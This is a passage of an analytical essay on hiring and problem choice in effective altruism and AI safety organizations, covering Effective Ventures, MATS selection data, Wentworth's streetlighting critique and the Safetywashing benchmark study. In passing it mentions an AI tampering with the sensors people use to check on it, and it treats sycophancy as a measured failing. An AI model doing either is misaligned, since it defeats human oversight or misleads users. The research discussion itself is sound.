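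Recruiting insiders does make conflicts of interest more likely. In a community where people work, live and socialize together, the trustees who know it best are also the most likely to have a friend, a former colleague or a second employer with a stake in a decision. Robinson describes this as a trade-off between context and conflicts of interest. He even worries that the new trustees have become so careful about recusing themselves that the board sometimes loses useful votes.

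Both boards turned over completely after the collapse. The criteria for new members put more weight on operational experience and integrity, and less on philosophy and familiarity with EA. The charities also appointed chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff. But when the American charity looked for someone to replace Robinson, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, a long search found nobody with enough of both operations experience and knowledge of the EA community. The search was probably harder because the charity was closing, after the boards decided in 2023 to turn every project into an independent body. The closure has been slow, and CEA was still part of Effective Ventures when it reported on its work in 2025. By then CEA's own staff had grown from 42 to 66. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* lists staffing and recruitment capacity as the organization's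 biggest bottlenecks.

### Whether outside experts did better

Robinson concluded that EA organizations often underrate experience relative to intelligence and value alignment. He thought this applied more to some posts than others. Accounting has established methods that suit almost any charity, so a clever generalist who tries to work them out from first principles will do the job worse. Value alignment matters most for researchers who compare causes, because their rankings depend directly on whose welfare they count and how much.

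Robinson thinks law falls somewhere in between. After FTX collapsed, outside lawyers strongly advised the charities to say nothing about the company in public, and for months the staff largely complied. When managers pressed for the reasoning, they often found the advice too broad and were able to relax it. The lawyers were minimizing legal risk and weren't accounting for the trust the charities were losing by staying silent. Robinson's solution is to pair outside specialists, chosen mainly for expertise, with an in-house lawyer who shares the organization's aims well enough to question their advice.

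Ben West, who co-wrote the analysis of CEA's applicants, had agreed that Effective Ventures should hire more outside experts. In a comment on Robinson's essay, he says he tried to support that view by listing every major problem he knew of at the charity in a spreadsheet and noting whether experts from outside EA had helped. To his dismay, outsiders had done better in some cases and insiders in about as many. A second commenter did a similar exercise and also got mixed results, with stark examples in both directions.

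These results count against the idea that outside expertise was a dependable remedy, and West's is more credible because it disappointed him. They don't settle whether the charity should have hired professionals sooner, because a list of major problems leaves out the ones that somebody prevented. If an experienced finance director had prevented eight problems out of ten and mishandled the other two, the spreadsheet would list only the two failures.

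Timing matters too. One reader of the exchange pointed out that an expert who arrives in the middle of a crisis inherits systems that insiders designed, like a new player joining an American football team that has trained for a different style of attack. Managers may also have called in experts for the hardest problems, where anybody would have struggled. Some outcomes are nearly impossible to judge. The lawyers' advice helped a great deal if it prevented a lawsuit, but nobody can know whether it did, and Robinson remains unsure whether the strict policy was a mistake.

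The two tallies probably cover many of the same episodes, so the second adds less than an independent sample would. Neither commenter listed the cases. West's remarks cover contractors as well as employees, and a law firm with many clients may behave quite differently from a staff lawyer. To learn more from such a record, an employer would have to write down at the start who was handling each problem and how hard it looked, and include years when little went wrong.

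Robinson replied that he and West might both be right. He wanted more weight on expertise because he thought EA organizations had gone to an extreme, but he accepted that alignment and general intelligence matter most in some situations. Those situations are hard to identify in advance. West cautioned that when people talk about "value alignment", they sometimes confuse someone who sincerely tries to do the job well, which is very valuable, with someone who professes to care about the mission but does nothing.

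### The 2026 interviews

By 2026, employers across AI safety faced the same choice. Two people trying to enter the field, one from business operations and one from technology management, contacted about 20 organizations to learn how they hired generalists, the field's word for staff in operations, management and programme posts. Twelve replied. The pair's first write-up drew on one written response and seven interviews, two of them with the same person. Most respondents worked in governance or field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people for AI safety work), and few worked in technical research groups.

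The pair then held 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals who were trying hard to enter the field and seven with organization leaders and people who match candidates to jobs. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in areas such as law, government and health care.

Most of these professionals came forward because of the first write-up, which argued that the route into the field was broken for people like them, so frustrated applicants are probably overrepresented. The pair also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking, and they acknowledged that they started with a remedy in mind, a fellowship for generalists. The interviews can illustrate how hiring goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

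The respondents agreed most about referrals. In the first round, four named personal connections as their most common way of hiring, and all but one of the rest implied the same. An employer who hires through referrals may never notice a shortage. The leader of one small research organization said that operations hiring was not among its main difficulties, and it had just filled its last gap through a referral. A capable candidate without connections would have had no chance at that job, and the organization had no reason to consider whom it had missed.

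Managers also tended to mistake unfamiliarity with the community for weak alignment. Five people on the hiring side described values questions that depended on knowing the community, such as which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had joined and whether they used the right terms. This mistake leads employers to reject committed newcomers and hire people who have learned to appear aligned.

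An EA fellowship on a CV used to substitute for such questions, because employers took it to mean that the candidate probably had the values and the basic knowledge. As AI safety grows beyond EA, fewer employers read it that way, and nothing has clearly replaced it. Three organizations said they found outside credentials hard to interpret, and nine candidates said they didn't know which signals mattered. One recruiter was told to look for "taste", judgement and a distinctive online presence, but was given no definition of any of them.

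A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience described a cruder misreading in her reply to an account of the interviews. She said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. In her own work, she had mostly designed responses to new problems with too little information and money, which is close to what AI safety employers say they want.

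### Alignment first or competence first

The hiring managers divided into two camps. The first looked primarily for value alignment. They argued that a committed recruit can learn about the field after starting, but that an employer can do little about a recruit who doesn't care. The second looked primarily for professional competence. They thought that low pay and uncertain prospects already deter people who don't care, so testing candidates' beliefs as well mainly drives away strong ones.

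The second camp's argument has weakened. Some AI safety employers now pay well, and writing tools have made applying almost effortless. Several managers said they could no longer infer much about genuine interest from the number of applications. One recruiter met candidates with perfectly tailored CVs who couldn't discuss the listed experience on a call. Accepting a modest salary is still a sign of commitment, but employers see it only at the end of the process.

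Alignment-first managers predict that skilled recruits who don't share the mission will handle routine work well but make poor decisions when the mission is at stake. Competence-first managers predict that committed recruits without professional experience will execute badly. The interviewers described these failures differently, linking poor decisions about the mission to missing context and poor execution to missing alignment. This seems to conflict with what the managers had told them, since the alignment-first camp thought context was the easy part to supply.

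Both predictions could be true. The managers disagree about which failing does more damage and which is easier to fix, and the answer may differ between a payroll officer and a director. The interviewers found that nobody in the field had tested either prediction systematically. A small nonprofit can't test them alone, because it appoints a head of operations only once every few years and never sees how the rejected candidates would have done. A group of employers could, if they scored candidates separately on commitment and skill, occasionally hired people who were strong on only one, and had someone who didn't know the scores grade their work a year later.

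The evidence so far is anecdotal, and most of it concerns the drawbacks of hiring insiders. One respondent managed operations teams whose members had no operations background and approached decisions like researchers, so they needed extra training and their work needed correction. Another had seen researchers take on management out of duty, then learn to lead people from courses and AI tools. A third had joined a six-year-old organization that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down former staff to find out. By contrast, one employer hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. This person learned enough within weeks, and the employer credited them with a very large effect.

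The argument for alignment in management posts is about incentives. A participant in an older EA discussion of operations hiring argued that organizations decay as they grow because people do what is good for themselves. For example, a manager may distort the figures, ask for staff she doesn't need, or choose a plan whose problems will appear after she has moved on. This behaviour doesn't show up as poor professional execution, and may look like talent for quite a while. Staff who care about the result are one check on it. However, the participant was defending alignment with the mission, and suggested that some employers could drop the requirement that recruits belong to the EA community.

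### Work tests

Managers in both camps relied on work tests when they hired for operations. In a work test, the candidate does a sample of the job, such as planning an event on a fixed budget, and the employer marks it. This lets managers avoid the argument about values and the need to interpret an unfamiliar CV. One organization found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in its trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well because they prioritized carefully and showed independent judgement.

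A test is only useful if it resembles the job, but one career-changer was tested on different skills from those in the job description. Research organizations have usually had little practice in assessing finance or communications staff, and several experienced candidates had interviewers who were still learning how to do it. An employer with no expert on staff may not recognize expert work, which is one reason to have an outside professional write and mark the test.

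Tests also take time. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Trials that require several days in person favour people who live near the office and don't need a visa. The interviewers calculated that if 500 people each spend four hours on an application, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and the person who gets the job accounts for only four of them. If 90% of the applications are hasty AI-written ones, the serious candidates still lose about 200 hours.

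Employers face a similar difficulty. One organization received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. At 30 seconds per CV, the rate one interviewee reported, a first reading would take under six hours. At five minutes per CV, it would take about 56 hours. A short test marked by software would let employers properly assess more applicants they don't know, though candidates may now use AI to complete it. It is easier for an overworked manager to ask a friend to recommend someone.

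### How scarce generalists are

The organizers of a new residency for generalists counted about 20 research fellowships in AI safety, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026, and about seven programmes for other kinds of work, which would train around 300 people. They concluded that the field was neglecting generalists. However, they also estimated that the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people doing everything else. Training places are therefore split between the two groups in roughly the same proportion as existing jobs, so the split alone doesn't prove a shortage of generalists.

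Vacancies are better evidence. According to the same organizers, an advertisement for a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for another kind of post may attract hundreds of people, of whom at most five meet the core requirements. The organizers based these figures on experience and anecdote, and they were recruiting for a programme to fix the problem. One manager in the interviews, however, reported that at least 20 candidates in every round looked ready to advance.

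The difference may lie in how each defines "qualified". The organizers' core requirements were strong mission alignment, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence. Requiring all three can create a shortage by itself. Suppose that of 500 applicants, 30% are committed, 20% are competent and 10% know the field. If the three traits are unrelated, only three applicants have all of them, while an employer willing to teach the field could choose from 30. In practice, people who know the field are mostly committed to it. If all of them are, ten applicants meet all three requirements, and dropping the knowledge requirement still triples the number who qualify.

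Weronika Zurek took a similar view of the market in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of the field's publications on hiring. She writes that employers want people who are both experienced and aligned for senior operations posts, but that candidates are mostly aligned juniors or unaligned seniors. Zurek had been in the field for four months, and she warns that a handful of organizations produce most of the published evidence. Still, her description fits both the failed search at Effective Ventures and the interviews, in which respondents saw enough keen young generalists but too few people with long experience of management, government or communications.

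BlueDot found the same demand when it spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. They struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. A few impressive projects could substitute for years of employment. A policy lead should have worked directly with government and know how to get a document to the right person. BlueDot concluded that the biggest barrier for capable newcomers was a lack of context, and it recommended its own free 30-hour course. It has an interest in that conclusion. If 30 hours does make a difference, an employer could reasonably offer the time after hiring someone.

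Employers' caution may make the shortage worse. Several of the career-changers had met organizations that would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. A bad hire is visible and unpleasant, while the harm from a vacancy is easy to overlook. Zurek notes that lacking a head of operations can stop an organization from taking on several researchers. At Effective Ventures, some staff argued during the crisis that they were too busy to run a hiring round. Robinson now thinks they should have left some problems unresolved for longer so they could get more help.

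### Which posts need context

People who recruit for the field often separate "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as managing programmes and finding talent. An expert who has never heard of AI safety can usually do a hard operations job. A programme manager, however, has to recognize which applicants, speakers or projects could matter, and an outsider may miss them. Zurek reports that nearly every operations post in a small organization needs some familiarity with the field, because the same person may pay the invoices and choose workshop guests. A larger organization can split the work and hire someone only for accounting.

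Employers disagree about how long newcomers take to acquire context. Several of the managers interviewed thought a competent senior professional could reach a working level in weeks. A reader who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted this. He thought such a newcomer would fall short without far more personal mentoring than anyone provides, and that managers who believed otherwise had low standards. He and the managers may have had different work in mind, since a new hire can probably learn enough in a few weeks to explain the organization to a new bank, but not nearly enough to decide which of two research agendas deserves an office.

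Research management is the most disputed case. One respondent said that a strong project manager without a research background would struggle, and another said that seniority mattered more. For ordinary operations posts, the respondent with the most hiring experience favoured people from other nonprofits, who already understand grant cycles, charity law and staff motivated by a cause. *AI Safety Needs Generalists* included a panellist with a more varied background, Joping Chai, who manages people and operations at Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. Chai had previously worked for a consultancy, an online retailer and Singapore's civil service.

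Field-building seems to need the most context. According to Zurek, even a junior field-builder needs a detailed picture of the risks, the organizations and the people, much of which nobody has written down. She had organized an EA community and still found the move long and bumpy, even with a six-month fellowship and a mentor. When a reader questioned her claim that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety, Zurek answered that such people exist but don't gather anywhere an employer could advertise, and probably don't have "field-building" in their job titles. A second reader was unconvinced and pointed to environmental, labour and voter-registration movements with decades of practice. The Sierra Club has some four million members and a chapter in every American state. Even on Zurek's account, the difficulty is finding these people, which a recruiter could do,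 and that difficulty is no evidence that their skills wouldn't transfer.

Grantmaking is similar. By one estimate that Zurek cites, only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety. One of them told her that funders usually have to choose between an aligned beginner and an experienced outsider, that the outsiders have not always done well, and that a young person with the right values is normally the better choice. The grantmaker added that years of political advocacy teach less than one might expect, because advocates seldom find out what worked. This is a good argument against valuing that experience highly, but it applies equally to the beginner, who will learn from the same poor feedback, and the grantmaker had also started young. The choice may become more pressing, because Zurek expected a stock-market flotation by the AI company Anthropic to bring in far more money than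 the field was ready to manage.

### When outsiders come to set strategy

Someone hired for a post that needs no context may later move into one that does. The sceptical reader from Australia and New Zealand said an employer can either hire for skill alone and strictly limit how far the person may rise, accepting some awkwardness, or require reasonable alignment and a grasp of strategy from the start. The first option might suit an accountant who is happy to remain one. But another organization could later hire the accountant for a job they are wrong for, because they now have AI safety experience on their CV.

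In the health-worker experiment in Zambia, the prospect of a career drew in more capable applicants, who performed better once hired. Telling operations staff they can never lead is a worse recruiting message than the experiment's service poster, and an AI safety group that does so will presumably lose many of the ambitious professionals it hoped to attract.

Senior posts cannot always exclude strategy either. EA organizations had repeatedly approached an anonymous manager with about nine years' experience about senior operations roles. The candidate recalled that one organization's hiring manager more or less said the new recruit would have no part in the biggest strategic decisions, for lack of a technical background. The candidate expected to share the blame if the organization failed and so wanted a say in its direction. Many of the advertised jobs were also unattractive because they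 consisted of whatever tasks the existing leaders disliked. Employers may therefore be causing some of the shortage of senior operations staff.

A reader of that account agreed with most of it but thought the people at the top should share the organization's ethics and long-term goals. Otherwise, the reader expected them to spend their time in very long debates about how its work was supposed to do any good. The anonymous manager wanted a dissenter in those debates. An employer hiring a chief operating officer has to choose between these views before making the offer, because that person will influence strategy from the first week.

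For junior and specialist posts, the alignment test can wait. Suppose one in five outside recruits eventually seeks a post with power over strategy. If the employer tests all five when hiring them, it may turn away good accountants over a promotion most of them will never want. If it waits, it has to judge only one, and it can go by several years of her conduct instead of an hour's interview. She will also have had time to learn the field and decide what she thinks of it. The employer should tell recruits when hiring them that leadership posts carry this extra test, because someone who discovers it after years in the job has reason to feel cheated. This approach does not protect the next organization that hires an untested recruit, which will see an experienced AI safety professional and may not think to ask about alignment.

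## Research training programmes and the choice of problems

Researchers often decide which problems an AI safety organization works on, whereas accountants rarely do. Supporters of value-aligned hiring say that researchers who lack a prioritization framework drift toward easy or fashionable problems. Training programmes are a good place to look for this drift because newcomers begin work on their first safety problem there.

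### How the framework ranks problems

The framework that effective altruists usually use estimates how much good one more person would do by working on a problem. It multiplies three factors:

- Importance: the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- Tractability: the percentage of the problem that people would solve if the work on it grew by 1%.
- Neglectedness: the percentage by which one more person would increase that work.

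As a formula:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in work) × (% increase in work ÷ extra person)

The middle units cancel, which leaves good done per extra person. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of it | 10 | 50 |
| Share solved by 1% more work | 0.2% | 0.04% |
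| People already working on it | 200 | 20 |
| Increase in work from one more person | 0.5% | 5% |
| Good done by one more person | 1 | 10 |

One more researcher does ten times as much good on the harder problem as on the easier one, because the harder problem matters more and has few people working on it. A researcher who considers only ease will pick the easier one, where the same proportional increase in effort produces five times as much progress.

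The result depends heavily on tractability, which is very hard to estimate for a problem nobody has solved. If 1% more work would solve only 0.004% of the harder problem, the two problems would score equally, and below that figure the easier one would score higher. Researchers could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the tractability of, say, controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The choice of an easy problem therefore doesn't show whether someone skipped the calculation or did it carefully with a pessimistic estimate.

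### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS runs one of the best-known training programmes. In its advertisement for summer 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years. Fellows work for 12 weeks with a mentor, often from a leading AI company or a safety nonprofit, and receive a $15,000 stipend, housing and a computing budget.

About 2,200 people applied for that summer, and about 120 received offers. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application records, describes three stages. MATS first used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then used a language model to grade the rest. For experimental research, the grade gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical skills such as programming and mathematics, and 15% to soft skills. Roughly the top 600 could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked the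 people they wanted.

Motivation did not count toward that grade, but MATS also asked applicants to rank a list of AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. This is the closest the process comes to testing for a prioritization framework, although it checks applicants' conclusions and not their reasoning. An applicant who had read the relevant essays the night before would therefore score higher than one who had thought hard and arrived at an unusual order.

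*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, divided applicants into fifths by this score:

| Applicants by risk-ranking score | Average score | Share that a mentor ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

The highest scorers were four times as likely to appear on a mentor's list as the lowest, but the scores of successful and unsuccessful applicants overlapped widely. A randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked would outscore one whom no mentor ranked about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants reported was almost useless as a predictor, at 52.5% on the same measure. CEA's checklist of effective altruist activities had also been a weak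 predictor of who would get hired.

Much of the score's apparent power came from the earlier stages, since people with low scores seldom reached the stage of applying to mentors. Among the applicants who reached it, *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that combining the risk score with the skills grade raised the figure from about 68% to 70.5%, a gain small enough to be chance. Applicants who agreed with MATS about the risks did better, but mentors seem to have selected mostly for other qualities.

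### Whether motivation predicts good work

MATS also has some evidence on how well fellows do once admitted. Mentors score their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. In two cohorts, reviewers had also rated applicants' motivation for AI safety, research independence, publications and technical ability. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all the application data explained 34% of the variation in mentors' scores in one of those cohorts and 26% in the other. Even those figures are probably too high, because they were fitted to only 67 and 55 fellows. No single feature was a strong predictor in every cohort the analysis covered.

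The scores also do not separate motive from ability. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation across the four ratings, depending on the cohort. Fellows whom mentors considered skilled usually got high marks for mission alignment too. Committed people may do better research, or mentors who are pleased with a fellow's results may rate that fellow highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. An employer who asks a MATS mentor whether a former fellow cares about the mission may mostly learn whether the mentor liked the fellow's work.

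Conventional tests did no better. Over three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors later rated them. This may be partly because MATS had already turned away most of the weak programmers, so those admitted differed little in coding skill.

Some people think MATS now selects too little for commitment. In a public argument in late 2025, one critic said that half of the recent fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. A MATS representative disagreed, pointing out that the programme had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025. He agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who could do machine-learning research, and he considered this an improvement. A former fellow who had attended an early and a later cohort partly agreed with both. He had met some fellows who seemed never to have thought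 about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it.

The acceptance rate doesn't do much to answer the critic's worry that applicants now had reason to game the programme. It shows that MATS can be choosier, but a programme that leads to well-paid jobs will attract careerists as well as people committed to AI safety.

### Who chooses the research question

Applicants apply to a mentor's "stream", which already has a subject, so a fellow's own priorities influence the first project less than one might expect. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes the application of someone who joined a stream run by OpenAI's safety team in autumn 2026 with no machine-learning or AI safety experience on their CV. They applied to nine streams, answering 14 questions in about 4,500 words, and eight rejected them.

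Applicants were most often asked to discuss a research direction that interested them. The writer regretted writing an essay on a technique that everybody was discussing at the time, and advises choosing a topic that other applicants will avoid. So applicants have a reason to avoid popular topics, at least within the area their mentor has picked.

MATS in turn picks the mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked for 223 fellows, and MATS expected to accept 80. It wanted to base its choice on what experts from different parts of the field thought of the various research directions. Much of the prioritizing therefore happens before any fellow arrives. If the experts and the mentor chose well, a fellow who has never heard of neglectedness can spend 12 weeks on an excellent problem, and being a devoted effective altruist does not guarantee a fellow a good one.

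Any drift may therefore begin with the experts and mentors. According to a MATS retrospective, 52% of fellows' presentations in winter 2023–24 featured interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. This concentration looks like fashion, although it could also reflect what a group of well-informed people thought most valuable. One observer who had worried about it at the time said that MATS later moved away from it.

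Fellows also have to think about their next job. At the end of that winter's programme, more than 60% named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. A mentor may be happy for a fellow to spend three months thinking about a hard question, but the fellow will soon be competing for jobs with people who have finished a paper. Caring about the mission doesn't remove this pressure and could even increase it, since someone who badly wants to stay in the field has more to lose by leaving the programme without a paper.

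### What the alumni do

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly on AI safety or security and that about 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Zurek gives the same 80% figure for people who took part before 2025. Zurek also cites a separate count of around 80% across several programmes, though its compiler warned against relying on it.

The most detailed published figures come from a 2024 MATS survey, which 72 alumni of its first four programmes (46%) answered. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. Two more alumni working on capabilities replied too late to be included, and counting them would have raised the share to about 4%.

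Because 54% of those surveyed didn't reply, the true share working on alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents did, to about 90%, if they all did. People who have left a field probably answer its surveys less often, so the reported 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

Newer data on capabilities work is patchy. Someone from the programme later said its career records showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. If 80% are in safety, that ratio would put about 10% in capabilities, far more than the survey found. Another tally of fellowship participants estimated that 4.5%, about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The two estimates probably cover different groups and draw the line between safety and capabilities differently. An opt-in survey from late 2025 doesn't help, because its table and written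 summary give different figures for how many alumni work at AI safety organizations.

None of these figures separates alumni by motive or by whether they came from effective altruism. Zurek suspects that fellows who care less about the mission are more likely to leave the field afterwards, but also notes that a programme makes a bigger difference when it persuades one of them to stay. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. That may show commitment, but ambitious people also have a strong reason to take part unpaid, because the programme introduces them to the field's leading researchers.

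The 80% figure counts alumni who stay in the field, whether they spend five years on a fashionable but unimportant safety problem or solve a vital one. It therefore does not show how well they choose problems, which is what the claim about prioritization concerns. Alumni's descriptions of their plans give a few hints about how they choose. One had about ten project ideas and intended to start with the "quicker, tractable ones". This looks like the drift that supporters of value alignment predict, but the person also wanted results that other researchers would build on, which is a reasonable way to choose.

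### Wentworth's case that the field searches where the light is

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has mentored at MATS, thinks most of the field has already drifted. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares it to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth attributes the drift to two processes that can happen without anyone being cynical.

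Selection is one influence on which problems researchers work on. For example, two graduates, Alice and Bob, might enter a programme such as MATS. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, finds after a few months that she is making no progress, and moves to another area. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge which is right. He gets some small but tangible results and keeps going. Funders keep paying him because they can see his progress but can't easily tell whether it matters.

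As a hypothetical example of how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 newcomers start, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year, 80% of those on easy problems have enough results to get their grants renewed, compared with 30% of those on hard problems. After two renewals, 32 people remain on easy problems and four or five on hard ones. About 88% of those remaining therefore work on easy problems, even though no one has changed their mind about what matters.

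A values screen would help, but not enough. Even if it led 80 of the 100 newcomers to start on hard problems, about seven people would remain on hard problems after two renewals and about 13 on easy ones, so easy problems would still account for nearly two-thirds of those left.

The other process happens in a researcher's own thinking. Carol, another of Wentworth's examples, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without trusting the sensors, can't see where to start, and returns to something easier. Sometimes she then justifies the choice, for instance by saying that the easier work will help with near-term systems. More often she doesn't need to, because her friends already treat the work as useful.

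Wentworth also describes selection by employers. A company's chief executive hears two theories of AI risk. One implies that racing to build AGI is reckless, and the other can be read as allowing it. The executive adopts the second as the company's official view. Researchers who join later inherit a set of problems that suits the company, whatever their own values.

Wentworth blames much of the drift on people from effective altruism, whom one would expect to resist it if it were mainly a matter of values. He says that EA student clubs had become the main route into alignment, and that they supplied fairly ordinary science and engineering students who lacked the technical knowledge to find a way into the hard problems. His remedy, a kind of professional hiring, is to recruit people with roughly the ability and training of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form their own community.

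A supporter of value-aligned hiring could fairly answer that joining a student club doesn't prove that someone has absorbed the framework. By the same reasoning, familiarity with the community, which several employers screen for, is a poor sign of the trait they want.

### The replies to Wentworth

In one of many replies to *The Field of AI Alignment*, a commenter familiar with MATS's figures wrote that only about 20% of fellows in the last four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. The largest sources of applicants were personal recommendations and posts on the social network X, while AI safety student groups came sixth. This weakens the essay's complaint about student clubs, at least for MATS, but not its selection argument, which applies wherever people come from.

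A more basic objection, made by a later reviewer of the essay, is that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is people correctly prioritizing tractable problems. The framework supports this objection in principle, because a problem on which nobody can make progress scores zero however important it is. Wentworth might answer that tractability depends on who is doing the work, and that a problem hopeless for Carol may be tractable for a physicist, but Carol would still be right to leave that problem alone.

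Wentworth's critics also pointed to the opposite mistake, persisting with a hard problem that turns out to be the wrong one. Theorists disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, once listed 27 points on which he differed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the field's oldest institute. Some theorists must be wrong, so researchers who stick with a hard problem may spend years on one that doesn't matter. One commenter guessed that this had done about as much harm as streetlighting. Another thought the field's worst error had been spending too long on abstract theory before experimenting with real systems, because people reason badly when they go a long time without anything to correct them.

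Leo Gao, another participant, compared the argument with an old one in AI. Many language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that avoided the real problem of meaning, but the networks turned out to be major progress. Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. Gao answered that the same had been true of capabilities research, where academics disliked or ignored several of the results that later mattered most. This supports Gao's case that a field can succeed despite its fashions, but it also suggests that following colleagues is an unreliable way to pick the right problem.

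Their exchange also makes the MATS figures harder to interpret. Interpretability featured in 52% of presentations in winter 2023–24, but Wentworth said that he doesn't usually count it among the approaches he was attacking. He added that it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have. A topic can be both fashionable and worthwhile, so the number of people working on it is a poor test of whether they chose it badly.

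A more sympathetic reviewer agreed with much of the essay, including its criticism of EA recruitment, but doubted that researchers need to aim at the problem at all. This reviewer thought that people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do excellent alignment work by trying to understand how minds and networks function. If so, an employer might do better to look for scientific curiosity than for a method of ranking problems. However, curiosity about how AI systems work could just as easily lead to a job making them more powerful.

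Several junior researchers thought the funding system was a large part of the problem. One had stopped chasing papers over the previous six months and was happier, but said that short grants, which require visible progress, had delayed the change. A doctoral student in physics, the sort of person Wentworth wants, asked how to get started and worried that MATS would push them into streetlight research. Some commenters recommended MATS anyway, for the mentors and the chance to argue about priorities. Another said the programme would use up the student's energy and surround them with people who expected quick results. A commenter who defended MATS partly agreed and wanted some fellows to have one or two years of unconditional funding.

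Longer grants would also help in the example of the 100 newcomers. If funders reviewed people once instead of twice over the same period, at the same renewal rates, 40 people would remain on easy problems and 15 on hard ones. Although 73% would still be on easy problems, more than three times as many people would be working on hard ones as with two reviews, and nobody would have to test the newcomers' beliefs. However, funders would also support more people who are simply making no progress.

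### Safety-washing and the benchmark study

A related worry is safety-washing (modelled on "greenwashing"), the practice of presenting work as AI safety when it mainly serves capability, profit or reputation. It can be deliberate, but it can also happen when a sincere researcher picks a measure of safety that improves whenever AI systems get smarter.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common such measures were. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark (a standard test for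 comparing systems), and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and a negative one means more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
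| MT-Bench | Giving answers people like | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first five safety benchmarks measured general ability about as well as tests designed for the purpose. A company could train a larger model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety. Under the framework, extra safety researchers add little on such a measure, because companies will improve it anyway. The negative figures for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy suggest that greater capability alone wouldn't fix these problems and may make them worse.

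QuALITY and GPQA are common tests in research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't check for themselves. Ren and colleagues write that this subject had attracted effective altruist (EA) researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, while most other AI researchers had paid it little attention. On their account, people who shared EA's values gathered around a subject whose usual tests measured little more than ability. Researchers who share a framework may follow their own community's fashions instead of the wider profession's.

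This is a passing remark, not backed by a count of who worked on what. The framework also treats neglect by most researchers as a reason to choose a subject. And a test that tracks ability across models can still be useful for studying oversight. Suppose a non-expert judges a model's answers to science questions correctly 50% of the time, and 70% with a new method of oversight. The model hasn't changed, so the gain comes from the method. Ren and colleagues accept this reasoning for the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They say the score can be informative for comparing techniques on one model but is misleading for comparing different models. They object that much work on oversight had in practice turned into raising scores on mathematics and question-answering.

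The correlations were measured in 2024 and could differ for newer models and tests. The most capable models in the study included Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are now far behind the best systems. The more lasting result is that arguments alone were a poor guide to which benchmarks measured something distinct from capability. For most topics, Ren and colleagues set out plausible arguments for and against treating the topic as safety research, but found that they needed data to determine how far the tests overlapped with capability. They recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Without that number, a researcher with excellent values and a careful ranking of problems could still have picked the wrong test.

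### A comparison that MATS could make

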